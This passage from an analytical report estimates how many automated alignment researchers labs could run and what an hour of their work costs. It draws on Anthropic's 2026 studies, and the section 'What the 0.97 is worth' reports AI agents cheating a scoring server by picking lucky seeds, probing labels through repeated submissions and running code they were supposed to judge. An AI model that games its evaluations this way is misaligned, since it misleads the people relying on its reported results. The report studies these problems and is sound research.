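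Finnveden assumes that 100 tokens match one second of a human researcher's work, and admits that he more or less made the number up. That is 360,000 tokens per hour of research, close to the middle guess in the table above. He also assumes that ten parallel streams produce ten tokens each. At 50 tokens a second, each stream takes a fifth of a second, so the AI researcher works at five times human speed. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so each month of the coalition's lead allows 15 months of research.

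Finnveden puts the number of researchers at 15,000, but his own assumptions imply about three times that. At 100 tokens per second of research work, 23 million tokens a second gives 230,000 seconds of research work every second. If each researcher works at five times human speed, that is 46,000 researchers. Finnveden divides by 15 instead of five, which lowers the number of researchers to account for their longer working day, even though he has already used the longer day to get the 15 months.

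The larger version uses 1,000 times as much training compute and trains the model in four months instead of 12. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so the model trains on about 32 times as much text. Because training also takes a third of the time, 3D/t rises about a hundredfold. For each month of its lead, the coalition would get 1.5 million researchers working for 15 months, or almost two million years of research work.

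The main obstacle is getting enough chips. The smaller scenario needs a quarter of the world's 2023 capacity, or about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had that many by itself at the end of 2025, so one company could now run this scenario. The larger scenario needs 1,000 times as much work in a third of the time, which takes 3 billion H100e. By Epoch AI's count, chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, it will reach 3 billion around 2030, and the coalition would need all of it.

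Finnveden lists other ways for the scenario to fail. The AIs' work might depend on a small number of slow human supervisors. Someone could steal the models, which would end the lead at once. And a coalition that needs to pay for its training by selling access to its AIs may leak how it built them.

### Leike's thousands of years a week

Leike wanted automated alignment researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week. At 2,000 hours a year, a thousand years of work is 2 million hours. A copy that works at human speed and never stops would do 168 hours of work a week, so doing a thousand years of work a week would take about 11,900 copies. Five thousand years a week would take about 60,000.

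His other remark, about "millions of virtual human equivalents", is much more ambitious. A million people working normal hours do about 20,000 years of work a week.

The smaller target takes about 2,000 H100e. At 300,000 tokens per hour of research, 2 million hours take 6 × 10¹¹ tokens, which is about a million tokens a second over a week. Each chip generates 500 tokens a second. If an hour of research takes between 30,000 and 1 million tokens, the target takes between 200 and 6,600 H100e. We estimated in the last section that the Superalignment team had 1,000 to 2,000 H100e when OpenAI closed it, so it may have had almost enough chips to generate the tokens, though it had no AI that could have done the work.

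In AI 2027's forecast, experiments use 3.5 to 7 times as much compute as the thinking, so including them would bring the total to between 9,000 and 16,000 H100e for each thousand years of work a week. The middle reading of the pledge, 20,000 H100e, would then cover one or two thousand years of work a week, which is roughly the bottom of what Leike asked for. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because Leike gave no such calculation in 2023 and the inputs come from much later models.

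The target also requires nearly complete automation. If Leike's team had grown to a hundred people who did 1% of the work themselves and automated the rest, its output could have matched that of 10,000 people, or about 190 years of work a week. If they had done only 0.1% themselves, it could have reached about 1,900 years of work a week.

### Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents

Earlier estimates, including ones built on Finnveden's argument, implied that there would be tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents as soon as AI could match top experts. At the end of 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated far fewer. OpenAI had just shown o3, a model that got better results by thinking for much longer on each problem. Greenblatt argued that the first AIs to match top experts might work the same way, and so be very expensive to run.

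He took OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to be about $5 billion, or $570,000 an hour, and assumed it would triple each year for three years, reaching $15 million an hour. He also assumed that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that an AI doing the same work costs ten times as much. At that price, the budget would buy 5,000 hours of expert work every hour, day and night. Since people work only about a quarter of the hours in a week, that equals the work of 20,000 human experts.

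That fleet uses all of the company's compute, leaving none for experiments, training or customers. If the company used only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, the share AI 2027 forecasts, it could run 1,200.

The spending half of his estimate has held up well. Tripling $5 billion twice gives $45 billion for 2026, and Brockman testified to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year.

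The tenfold cost is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At $2 per GPU-hour, $3,000 buys 1,500 H100-hours, in which the chips from the earlier example would generate 2.7 billion tokens. The table's middle guess for the same hour of research was 300,000 tokens, about 9,000 times fewer. Some of the difference is due to quality, since Greenblatt has top experts in mind and the METR tasks are ordinary software work. But even software work can use a lot of tokens. According to a reader's comment on Finnveden's essay, a leading system on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix, and 11.8 million or more for the tenth of fixes that used the most.

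Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps as capable overall, and OpenAI trained it roughly a year and a half later, a 20-fold improvement per year. He expected even faster improvement once AI sped up the research. At 50-fold a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million in 12 months. When a commenter asked how long the shortage would last, he said three months or less seemed plausible.

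Recent token prices suggest much slower growth. If they keep falling by the 40% a year that Zhu estimated, a budget that pays for 20,000 human equivalents now would pay for only 33,000 after a year. This probably understates the improvement, because posted prices can stay high when chips are scarce, even if the underlying cost is falling. Still, the gap suggests that the 50-fold rate depends heavily on AI accelerating its own development.

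### The AI 2027 fleet

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes a leading company that deploys "hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants" internally by 2027. In the scenario's compute forecast, the company averages 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027 and uses 6% of them, about 400,000, to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each. By the last quarter, the same share of 15 million H100e runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each. The forecast's summary gives a larger figure for the end of the year, about 1 million copies at 500 words a second each, which is at least twice as much text as the quarterly figures imply.

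The AI 2027 forecast starts from memory speed. To write each token, a chip has to read the whole model from its memory, plus a record of what the copy has read and written so far. If many copies share a chip, one reading of the model serves all of them. In the forecast, a thousand hypothetical specialized chips in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Running the faster copies reduces total output by more than nine-tenths, from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Fast copies could still be worth having for work that has to happen in sequence, where adding more copies doesn't help.

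The chips' computing speed also limits the number of copies. Running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second means generating 69 million tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The 400,000 H100e can do only 8 × 10²⁰ at 8-bit precision, and about twice that at 4-bit precision if the chips support it. Even at 4-bit precision, the early 2027 fleet would have to run at 86% of its peak, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for real systems. At 30% utilization, the company could run perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. The forecast has the model shrinking to 2 trillion parameters later in the year, which eases the problem.

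The forecast's chip numbers look more accurate. It put a leading company's average for 2026 at 4 million H100e, which is consistent with a fourfold rise over the year from OpenAI's 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Most of these AIs would not be working on alignment, because the forecast allocates 3% of the company's internal compute to alignment in 2027 and 97% to capabilities. If the thinking compute is divided the same way, alignment would have 9,000 copies at the start of the year and 18,000 at the end. At 300,000 tokens per hour of research, even 9,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second would do the work of about 110,000 researchers, twice the number needed for Leike's thousand years of research a week. The utilization problem would reduce that work by a factor of three to six.

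The scenario's creators have since revised some of their views, which Filan (2026) said he would discuss with Lifland, one of the creators, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The fleet figures are from 2025 and may not match their current views.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has set similar goals. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, added that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

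OpenAI's AI research intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026). If 300,000 H100s only ran copies of the intern, at 50 tokens a second each, there would be 3 million copies. OpenAI surely had no use for that many, so most of the GPUs were presumably for experiments or for letting fewer AIs think for much longer.

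On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, up to tasks that would take a skilled person several days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* pointed out that the announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misalignment.

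According to figures released with the announcement, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per working day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. In May, the agents' total running time was still less than the staff's working time. The AI 2027 forecast guessed that the average OpenAI employee in 2024 used about 16 minutes of AI generation time a day.

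"Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If the research organization has 2,000 members (an invented figure), about 2,000 agents are running at any moment on a working day, far fewer than in the fleets estimated above.

We shouldn't convert the 3.1 into researcher-equivalents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that it measures how much work people hand to agents and can't show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's other data supports this, because it shows that people still steer the agents too closely for them to count as AARs. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

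OpenAI reports strong progress toward the March 2028 goal, which is much closer to an AAR. Under AI 2027's forecast, a leading company would have about 15 million H100e by late 2027. One percent of that, with the first example's assumptions, could run 1.5 million copies at 50 tokens a second. A shortage of chips to run the copies is therefore unlikely to stop OpenAI.

### Which fleets a laboratory could run

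Epoch AI's estimates of who holds the world's chips allow the same check for the other laboratories. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e, while Anthropic probably had 1 million or more and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned around 5 million, but Epoch AI guesses that slightly less than half of its compute served its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Meta owned 2.3 million and split them between its AI laboratory and its other business, such as choosing which ads and posts people see. These figures are tentative, and Epoch AI is least sure about Google and Meta.

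A thousand years of alignment research a week would take 2,000 H100e for the thinking, which is 0.1% of OpenAI's chips or 0.3% of xAI's. With experiments, the total might reach 1% of OpenAI's chips and 2–3% of xAI's. Any of the five companies could have spared that many chips at the end of 2025 if it had owned an AI that could do the work. Greenblatt's $15 million an hour would rent 7.5 million H100e at $2 per GPU-hour, more than four times what OpenAI had then. OpenAI would get close to that number by the end of 2026 if its fleet kept growing fourfold a year.

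So the number of available chips rules out very little apart from Finnveden's larger scenario. Whether 2,000 or 7.5 million H100e is closer to the truth depends on how much computation an hour of good research takes, and the evidence on that is poor.

The evidence is poorest for alignment, because only Leike's target and Finnveden's scenario are about alignment. The others count AI researchers in general or, in Epoch AI's case, workers on any task that GPT-5 could do. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", which is true of some of the work. Leike told Filan that his automated researcher would have two kinds of task. The first is ordinary machine learning, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second is deciding which experiments would make progress on a problem that experts still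 find vague and confusing. Leike expected the AI field as a whole to automate the first kind without his help, and saw automating the second as his team's job.

The token counts from software tasks fit the first group far better than the second, so an estimate for AI researchers in general probably overstates how many alignment researchers the same chips could provide, perhaps by a lot.

The table lists the main estimates, with the assumptions that do most to produce them.

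| Estimate | Date | Size of the fleet | Main assumptions | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, training cluster | 2023 | About 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second | A quarter of the world's 2023 chips trained the model for a year | AI work in general |
| Finnveden, cautious coalition | 2023 | 15,000 researchers for 15 months per month of lead, or 1.5 million with 1,000 times the training compute | 100 tokens match one second of human research | Alignment |
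| Leike | July 2023 | 11,900 copies for each 1,000 years of work a week | Copies work at human speed without breaks | Alignment |
| Greenblatt | Late 2024 | 20,000 human equivalents | All of a leading company's compute in about 2027, at ten times the cost of a human expert | AI research and other expert work |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 300,000 to 600,000 copies at 230 to 430 tokens a second | 6% of 7 to 15 million H100e, with memory speed as the limit | AI research, about 3% of it alignment |
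| Epoch AI | October 2025 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | 480,000 H100e, and 30,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour | Any task GPT-5 could do |
| OpenAI, research intern | Goal set October 2025, met September 2026 | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs planned, with people still directing the work | AI research in general |

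## What an hour of automated alignment research costs

The number of AARs a laboratory can run depends on how much compute an hour of good research takes. Researchers at Anthropic used AARs on alignment problems twice in 2026 and published hourly costs of $22 in April and $4 in August.

### Nine copies of Claude

The problem in the April study was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model has to train a stronger one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same problem, and its former leader, Jan Leike, co-wrote the study.

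The weak model labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong, and the strong model then trains on those labels. Ideally it picks up what the teacher was getting at without copying the mistakes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

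Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.75.

The main task was judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then they started nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing results, a code store, and a server that scored its predictions. Each also got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The AARs then chose their own ideas, wrote the code, trained the models and decided what to try next.

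The nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. They worked 800 hours in total, about 89 each, so they were running roughly three quarters of the time. The bill was about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, which the researchers report as $22.

That money paid for "compute and API calls" according to the researchers, and for "tokens and model training expenses" according to Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). So it includes both the AARs' thinking and their experiments, but neither account divides it between the two. It also seems to cover only those 800 hours. That would leave out the many earlier development runs the researchers mention, a second team of nine AARs that had no starting points and did worse, and what the researchers call substantial effort to build a test that was hard to cheat on.

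The AARs trained tiny models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. AI 2027 assumes that a leading company's model in early 2027 will have 10 trillion. Wen and colleagues chose the small models partly for speed, and each training run took less than two hours.

In the August study, Anthropic's researchers quote a rate of $150 an hour for human researchers. At that rate, the two people's seven days of work would cost about $17,000 if they worked eight hours a day. That is nearly the same as the AARs cost, but the humans scored far lower. The comparison is a bit unfair to the humans, because they were tuning old methods while the AARs were free to invent new ones.

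### What the 0.97 is worth

The AARs could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them practice on the test set. They exploited the setup in several ways. Some trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Some changed their answer to a single question and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose or fell. On a math task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, AARs ran the code they were supposed to be judging.

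The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the cheating entries, so the 0.97 didn't come from these tricks. It is probably still somewhat inflated, because the AARs chose among many methods by their score on the same test.

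The best method carried over to other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse.

Anthropic's researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the idea the AARs' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. If they are right, the best method has not been tried on the production system, and the failure is weaker evidence than the summary implies. The researchers suspect that they didn't extract a good enough signal from the larger model, and they tested only one simple way of doing so.

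The $18,000 bought a very good score on one problem and some evidence that the method works on related problems, but no demonstrated improvement to a real product.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AARs built on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

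For each failure, the researchers picked three to five public benchmarks. On each one, they measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. They also kept another benchmark hidden from the AARs to test whether the fixes generalized.

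Five AARs worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each AAR read a shared survey of the literature, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behavior. If the code passed, the AAR trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. A separate program scored the result, and the AAR started again. The AARs produced about 1,600 methods across the ten failures.

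The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). They also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract claimed that the methods preserved general capability. The newer abstract uses "largely preserving" instead. The change seems right, because scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 test questions, drops of that size were within the margin of error, so they passed the check.

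### The human comparison

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The researchers then implemented the proposals and scored them the same way as the AARs' proposals.

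The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that AARs closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. But it also reports that the AARs' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so one person got fairly close without running any experiments.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. An AAR team's result is also the best of about 150 tries, some of which scored well by luck. A human with the same 150 tries might well have done much better, but at half an hour of training per try, that would have taken about three days of GPU time.

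The AARs took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. That average includes three model failures on which they had almost nothing to beat. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the only one for power seeking was disqualified because it damaged the model's general abilities too much. On the other four failures, the AARs took 8.6 hours on average, with 2.8 for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), 7.4 for sycophancy, 9.7 for deception and 14.5 for jailbreaks.

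These are hours for a team of five, so 8.6 hours is about 43 AAR-hours, or $172 at $4 each. They are counted from the team's first idea, so they exclude the literature survey. The humans proposed five ideas for each of those four failures. At eight hours per idea and $150 an hour, five ideas cost up to $6,000. On these problems the AARs were cheaper by a factor of about 35, close to the ratio of the hourly rates.

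### Why $4 and $22 are different measurements

The two hourly figures look as if the price of AARs fell by four fifths in four months. They include different things.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AARs built on | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Hourly cost | $22 | $4 |
| Includes | API calls and the compute for training runs | API inference only |
| Size of the models they trained | 4 billion parameters, with a 0.5 billion teacher | 2 to 7 billion parameters |
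| Length of a training run | Under 2 hours | About 30 minutes |
| Human comparison | Two people tuning old methods for seven days | 28 people with up to eight hours per idea and no experiments |

The $4 covers the AAR's inference, but not the H200 that trains the models or whatever hardware scores them. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the $4 includes the other copies of Claude that check the code.

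The missing GPU time probably isn't very expensive. In *Low-Cost Autoresearch with HPC-AI.COM*, Li Lei paid about $1.60 to rent an H200 for an hour and a half, or just over $1 an hour. This is a low figure, since it comes from a chip-rental company advertising its own service. If each AAR used one H200 continuously at $1 to $3 an hour, the August cost would rise to between $5 and $7.

That still leaves a large gap, and nobody has published enough to explain it. If the April AARs' thinking had also cost $4 an hour, the other $18 would have gone on experiments, enough to rent nine GPUs for each AAR at $2 an hour. This is possible, since one of their better methods trained 16 copies of the model at a time. But the April AARs may also have used far more tokens. The August AARs started a fresh session for every method and kept their notes in a file, so they didn't have to reread a growing record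 of their work. Longer sessions would have cost more per hour even if the research was no better.

An AAR-hour is an hour of clock time, and the AAR might spend much of it waiting for a training run. An AAR that mostly waits appears to use little compute per hour.

### Two million hours

Leike wanted thousands of years of work a week. Each thousand would take about 11,900 copies running around the clock. In a week, those copies would work 2 million AAR-hours, which would cost about $44 million at the April rate or $8 million at the August rate. Human researchers at $150 an hour would cost $300 million for the same number of hours, if there were enough of them.

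The table also scales the costs up to a year and to 100,000 copies, which would work 876 million hours in a year. The $6 row adds the cost of a constantly busy H200 to the August figure.

| Cost per AAR-hour | 11,900 copies for a week | 11,900 copies for a year | 100,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (thinking only) | $8 million | $420 million | $3.5 billion |
| $6 (thinking and one GPU) | $12 million | $630 million | $5.3 billion |
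| $22 (April total) | $44 million | $2.3 billion | $19 billion |

The smaller fleet would cost between 1% and 5% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026, and the larger one between 7% and 39%. Under the middle interpretation of OpenAI's 2023 pledge, the 20,000 H100e would rent for about $350 million a year, enough to pay for 10,000 AARs at $4 an hour or 1,800 at $22.

These totals come from multiplying the cost of a few hundred hours by several thousand or several million. They assume that the last hour is as useful as the first, which is unlikely when thousands of AARs are looking for the same ideas. Even without that problem, there are reasons to think an hour of alignment research would cost a quite different amount at scale.

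### Problems without a score

Both studies used problems where a computer could grade every attempt. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is "unusually well-suited to automation", and admits that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. When a computer can't grade the work, people have to judge it. According to Chen and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that relying on human judgment can be dangerous as well as slow, because an automated researcher's errors can get past flawed human judges.

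Human oversight would add a lot to the cost. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of one agent that spent ten weeks designing neural networks, puts passive oversight at one to two hours a day during active phases. At $150 an hour, that adds $6 to $12.50 to each hour the agent runs, which is more than the AAR's own thinking cost in August. At the same ratio, 11,900 AARs would need 1,500 to 3,000 people watching them full time. A laboratory would surely find a way to supervise several AARs at once, but supervision would have to become far more efficient before its cost stopped mattering.

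The $4 also leaves out the human labor that goes into good benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let a team of AARs optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and minus 12% on a third, where it did worse than no training. The AARs needed several different benchmarks for each failure, and a person had to check about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark.

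Evidence is mixed on whether AARs also need people to choose their research directions. In April, giving each AAR a different starting point helped a lot. In August, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 that didn't. If the August result holds for harder problems, people would have less work to do, though the AARs were trying to raise a score that people had built for them.

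Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train AARs to judge the vaguer kinds of research. This would lower the cost of supervision, but the AARs would first have to be trustworthy judges.

### Longer experiments and bigger models

With 30-minute training runs, a team of AARs can try well over a hundred ideas in two days. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to show up only when a model works on a task for days, and an AAR studying those would need many long runs just to see the problem. Each finding would cost more, but an AAR-hour might cost less because the AAR would spend more of it waiting.

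In the architecture study, waiting in a queue or for training took about 90% of the ten weeks. The agent used tens of millions of tokens, or roughly 6,000 to 60,000 an hour, and its experiments took about 2,400 GPU-hours, or about $4,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. The gap between token and experiment costs is even larger in *MatHarness* (2026), an automated system for materials science. Its language models cost a few tens of dollars at most, while its physics simulations took hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours. Neither project has a full record of its token use, so these are rough estimates. For research like this, a laboratory can infer almost nothing about the budget it needs from the $4-an-hour figure.

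Larger models raise the cost further. Chen and colleagues gave 12 AARs a week to fix ten failures at once in an open model with 32 billion parameters, then did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. Each AAR had eight H100s, which cost $16 an hour at $2 per GPU-hour. Adding $4 for thinking brings the total to $20 per AAR-hour, not counting the machines that scored the results. The experiments cost four times as much as the thinking, within the range of 3.5 to 7 that AI 2027's forecast implies for AI research in general.

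The cost per attempt rose even more. In the main study, an AAR took at most an hour and a half per method, which cost about $9 at $6 an hour. On the larger models, an attempt took about six and nine hours and cost roughly $120 and $180, respectively. Those models are still small by the standards of a leading laboratory. If an AAR needed 100 H100s to experiment on something close to a current product, each hour would cost about $200, and Leike's week would cost $400 million. That week would also require 1.2 million H100s, which is most of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

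AARs may not need to do most of their work at that scale if what they learn from small models transfers. The April production trial gives reason to doubt that it will, but a second trial in August went better. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

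The winning set had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, apparently in the amount of data used, since neither account gives the compute or cost of the 60 hours. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training. The result is still the best evidence that a small search can produce something useful for a large model.

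### Prices and compute

The factors so far mostly raise the cost of useful research, but a company that owns the model probably spends less on tokens than API prices suggest. Those prices are a poor guide to the cost of the underlying computation, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that list prices differ more than tenfold between providers.

There is a similar gap between the August figure and the last section's chip estimate. By that estimate, 11,900 copies need about 2,000 H100e for their thinking, or 34 cents per copy per hour at $2 per GPU-hour. The August figure is 12 times higher. Some of the difference is presumably profit and idle capacity. But AARs also read a lot of text that the chip estimate ignored, and they may use far more than 300,000 tokens in an hour. If the whole difference were computation, Leike's thousand years a week would take about 24,000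 H100e for the thinking alone, slightly more than the 20,000 in the middle reading of the pledge.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents propose research, the cost of generating ideas differed about a hundredfold between the cheapest and most expensive models, while the cost of running the resulting experiments differed only about twofold. A laboratory could run most of its AARs on a cheap model and save the best one for hard decisions. If a better model wastes fewer experiments, the laboratory could instead run most AARs on that model, which would raise the hourly price but lower the cost of each result.

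A lab that is short of chips may not benefit from the low cost of computation. If customers would pay $4 for the tokens an AAR uses in an hour, using those chips for alignment research loses the lab up to $4 in sales, even if the electricity and hardware cost it 34 cents. At that rate, running 100,000 AARs continuously for a year would lose it up to $3.5 billion in revenue, not counting the cost of experiments.

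## Why more AI researchers may not mean proportionally more results

The cost of a fleet's work is the price per AAR-hour times the number of hours. The results may grow much more slowly than the cost, because AARs can't speed up every step of research and their experiments compete with them for the same chips.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the basic problem in 1967. He wanted to know how much faster a program runs on several processors when only part of it can be divided among them. If p is the fraction of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part goes, then

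speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose an alignment project takes a human team 100 days, of which 90 are spent reading, planning, coding and interpreting results, and 10 on a training run that nobody can shorten. If AARs do the 90 days of work 10 times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster overall. If they work 100 times as fast, it takes 10.9 days, and at 1,000 times it takes 10.1. Because the training run always takes 10 days, the overall speed-up stays below 10 times however many AARs there are. Increasing their speed from 100 to 1,000 times that of humans might take ten times as many AARs, and it saves less than a day.

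The speedup depends heavily on how much of the work can't be made faster. In the architecture study described in the last section, the agent spent about 90% of ten weeks waiting, so even instant thinking would only have cut the project to nine weeks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's programmers. If half their work used to be something other than coding, and that half is a strict bottleneck, then faster coding can at most double their output.

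Amdahl's law is too pessimistic about a fleet of AARs in one way. It describes a single project, but AARs waiting for one project's training run can start on another project. A laboratory with thousands of AARs could have thousands of projects waiting for training runs at once, and the number of chips available for those runs would limit its progress.

The law also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. Researchers with plenty of labor and few chips would presumably adapt, perhaps by thinking longer before each experiment, using smaller models, or stopping failing runs sooner. To estimate how much these changes would help, we need a model in which labor and compute can partly replace each other.

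### Labor and compute in one formula

Economists call such a model a production function. Tadepalli uses one that he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress is AI progress that comes from better methods rather than bigger training runs. Labor includes work by people and AIs, and compute means the compute used for experiments.

With experiment compute fixed, ten times the labor gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the progress. A hundred times the labor gives 12.6 times, and a thousand times gives 45. Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in AARs multiplies progress by only 3.5. Doubling progress through labor alone takes 3.5 times as much labor. If the laboratory increases both labor and compute tenfold, progress also increases tenfold.

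Even the 3.5 is probably too high for a fleet of copies, because ten times as many researchers is usually worth less than ten times as much labor. Greenblatt avoids this problem by measuring how much AI helps a company's staff in terms of "serial labor acceleration". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model), a fourfold acceleration means that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. If ten times as many AARs were worth only a fivefold acceleration, progress would rise 2.4-fold.

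The formula also implies that when AIs do all the labor, a laboratory makes the most progress by dividing a fixed stock of chips in proportion to the exponents, with 55% running AARs and 45% running their experiments. If OpenAI's pledge amounts to 20,000 H100e, the middle reading, that would be 11,000 for AARs and 9,000 for experiments. Here is how other splits compare.

| Chips for AARs | Chips for experiments | Progress, relative to the best split |
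|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 53% |
| 30% | 70% | 87% |
| 55% | 45% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 85% |
| 99% | 1% | 25% |

A laboratory can get the split fairly wrong without losing much, but it can't put nearly everything into AARs.

AI 2027 forecasts a very different split, with 3.5 to 7 times as much compute for experiments as for thinking. If that is the best split for a company whose labor is all AI, the exponent on labor would be only 0.13 to 0.22, and ten times as many AARs would raise progress by 33% to 67%. This isn't a measurement of the exponent, because the forecast may not describe an ideal split and its company also has human staff. But it makes the earlier figure of 3.5 look uncertain, even if the formula has the right shape.

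### How far labor can replace experiments

The shape depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same progress for the least money will multiply its ratio of compute to labor by 2^σ. The ratio doubles if σ is 1 and doesn't change if σ is 0.

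When σ is above 1, economists call labor and compute substitutes, and a large enough amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and the scarce input eventually sets a ceiling. Greenblatt's formula is the case where σ is exactly 1. The general version, which lets σ take any other value, is

progress = (0.45 × compute^r + 0.55 × labor^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

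The weights come from Greenblatt's formula, and both inputs start at 1. The table shows the progress from adding labor while experiment compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
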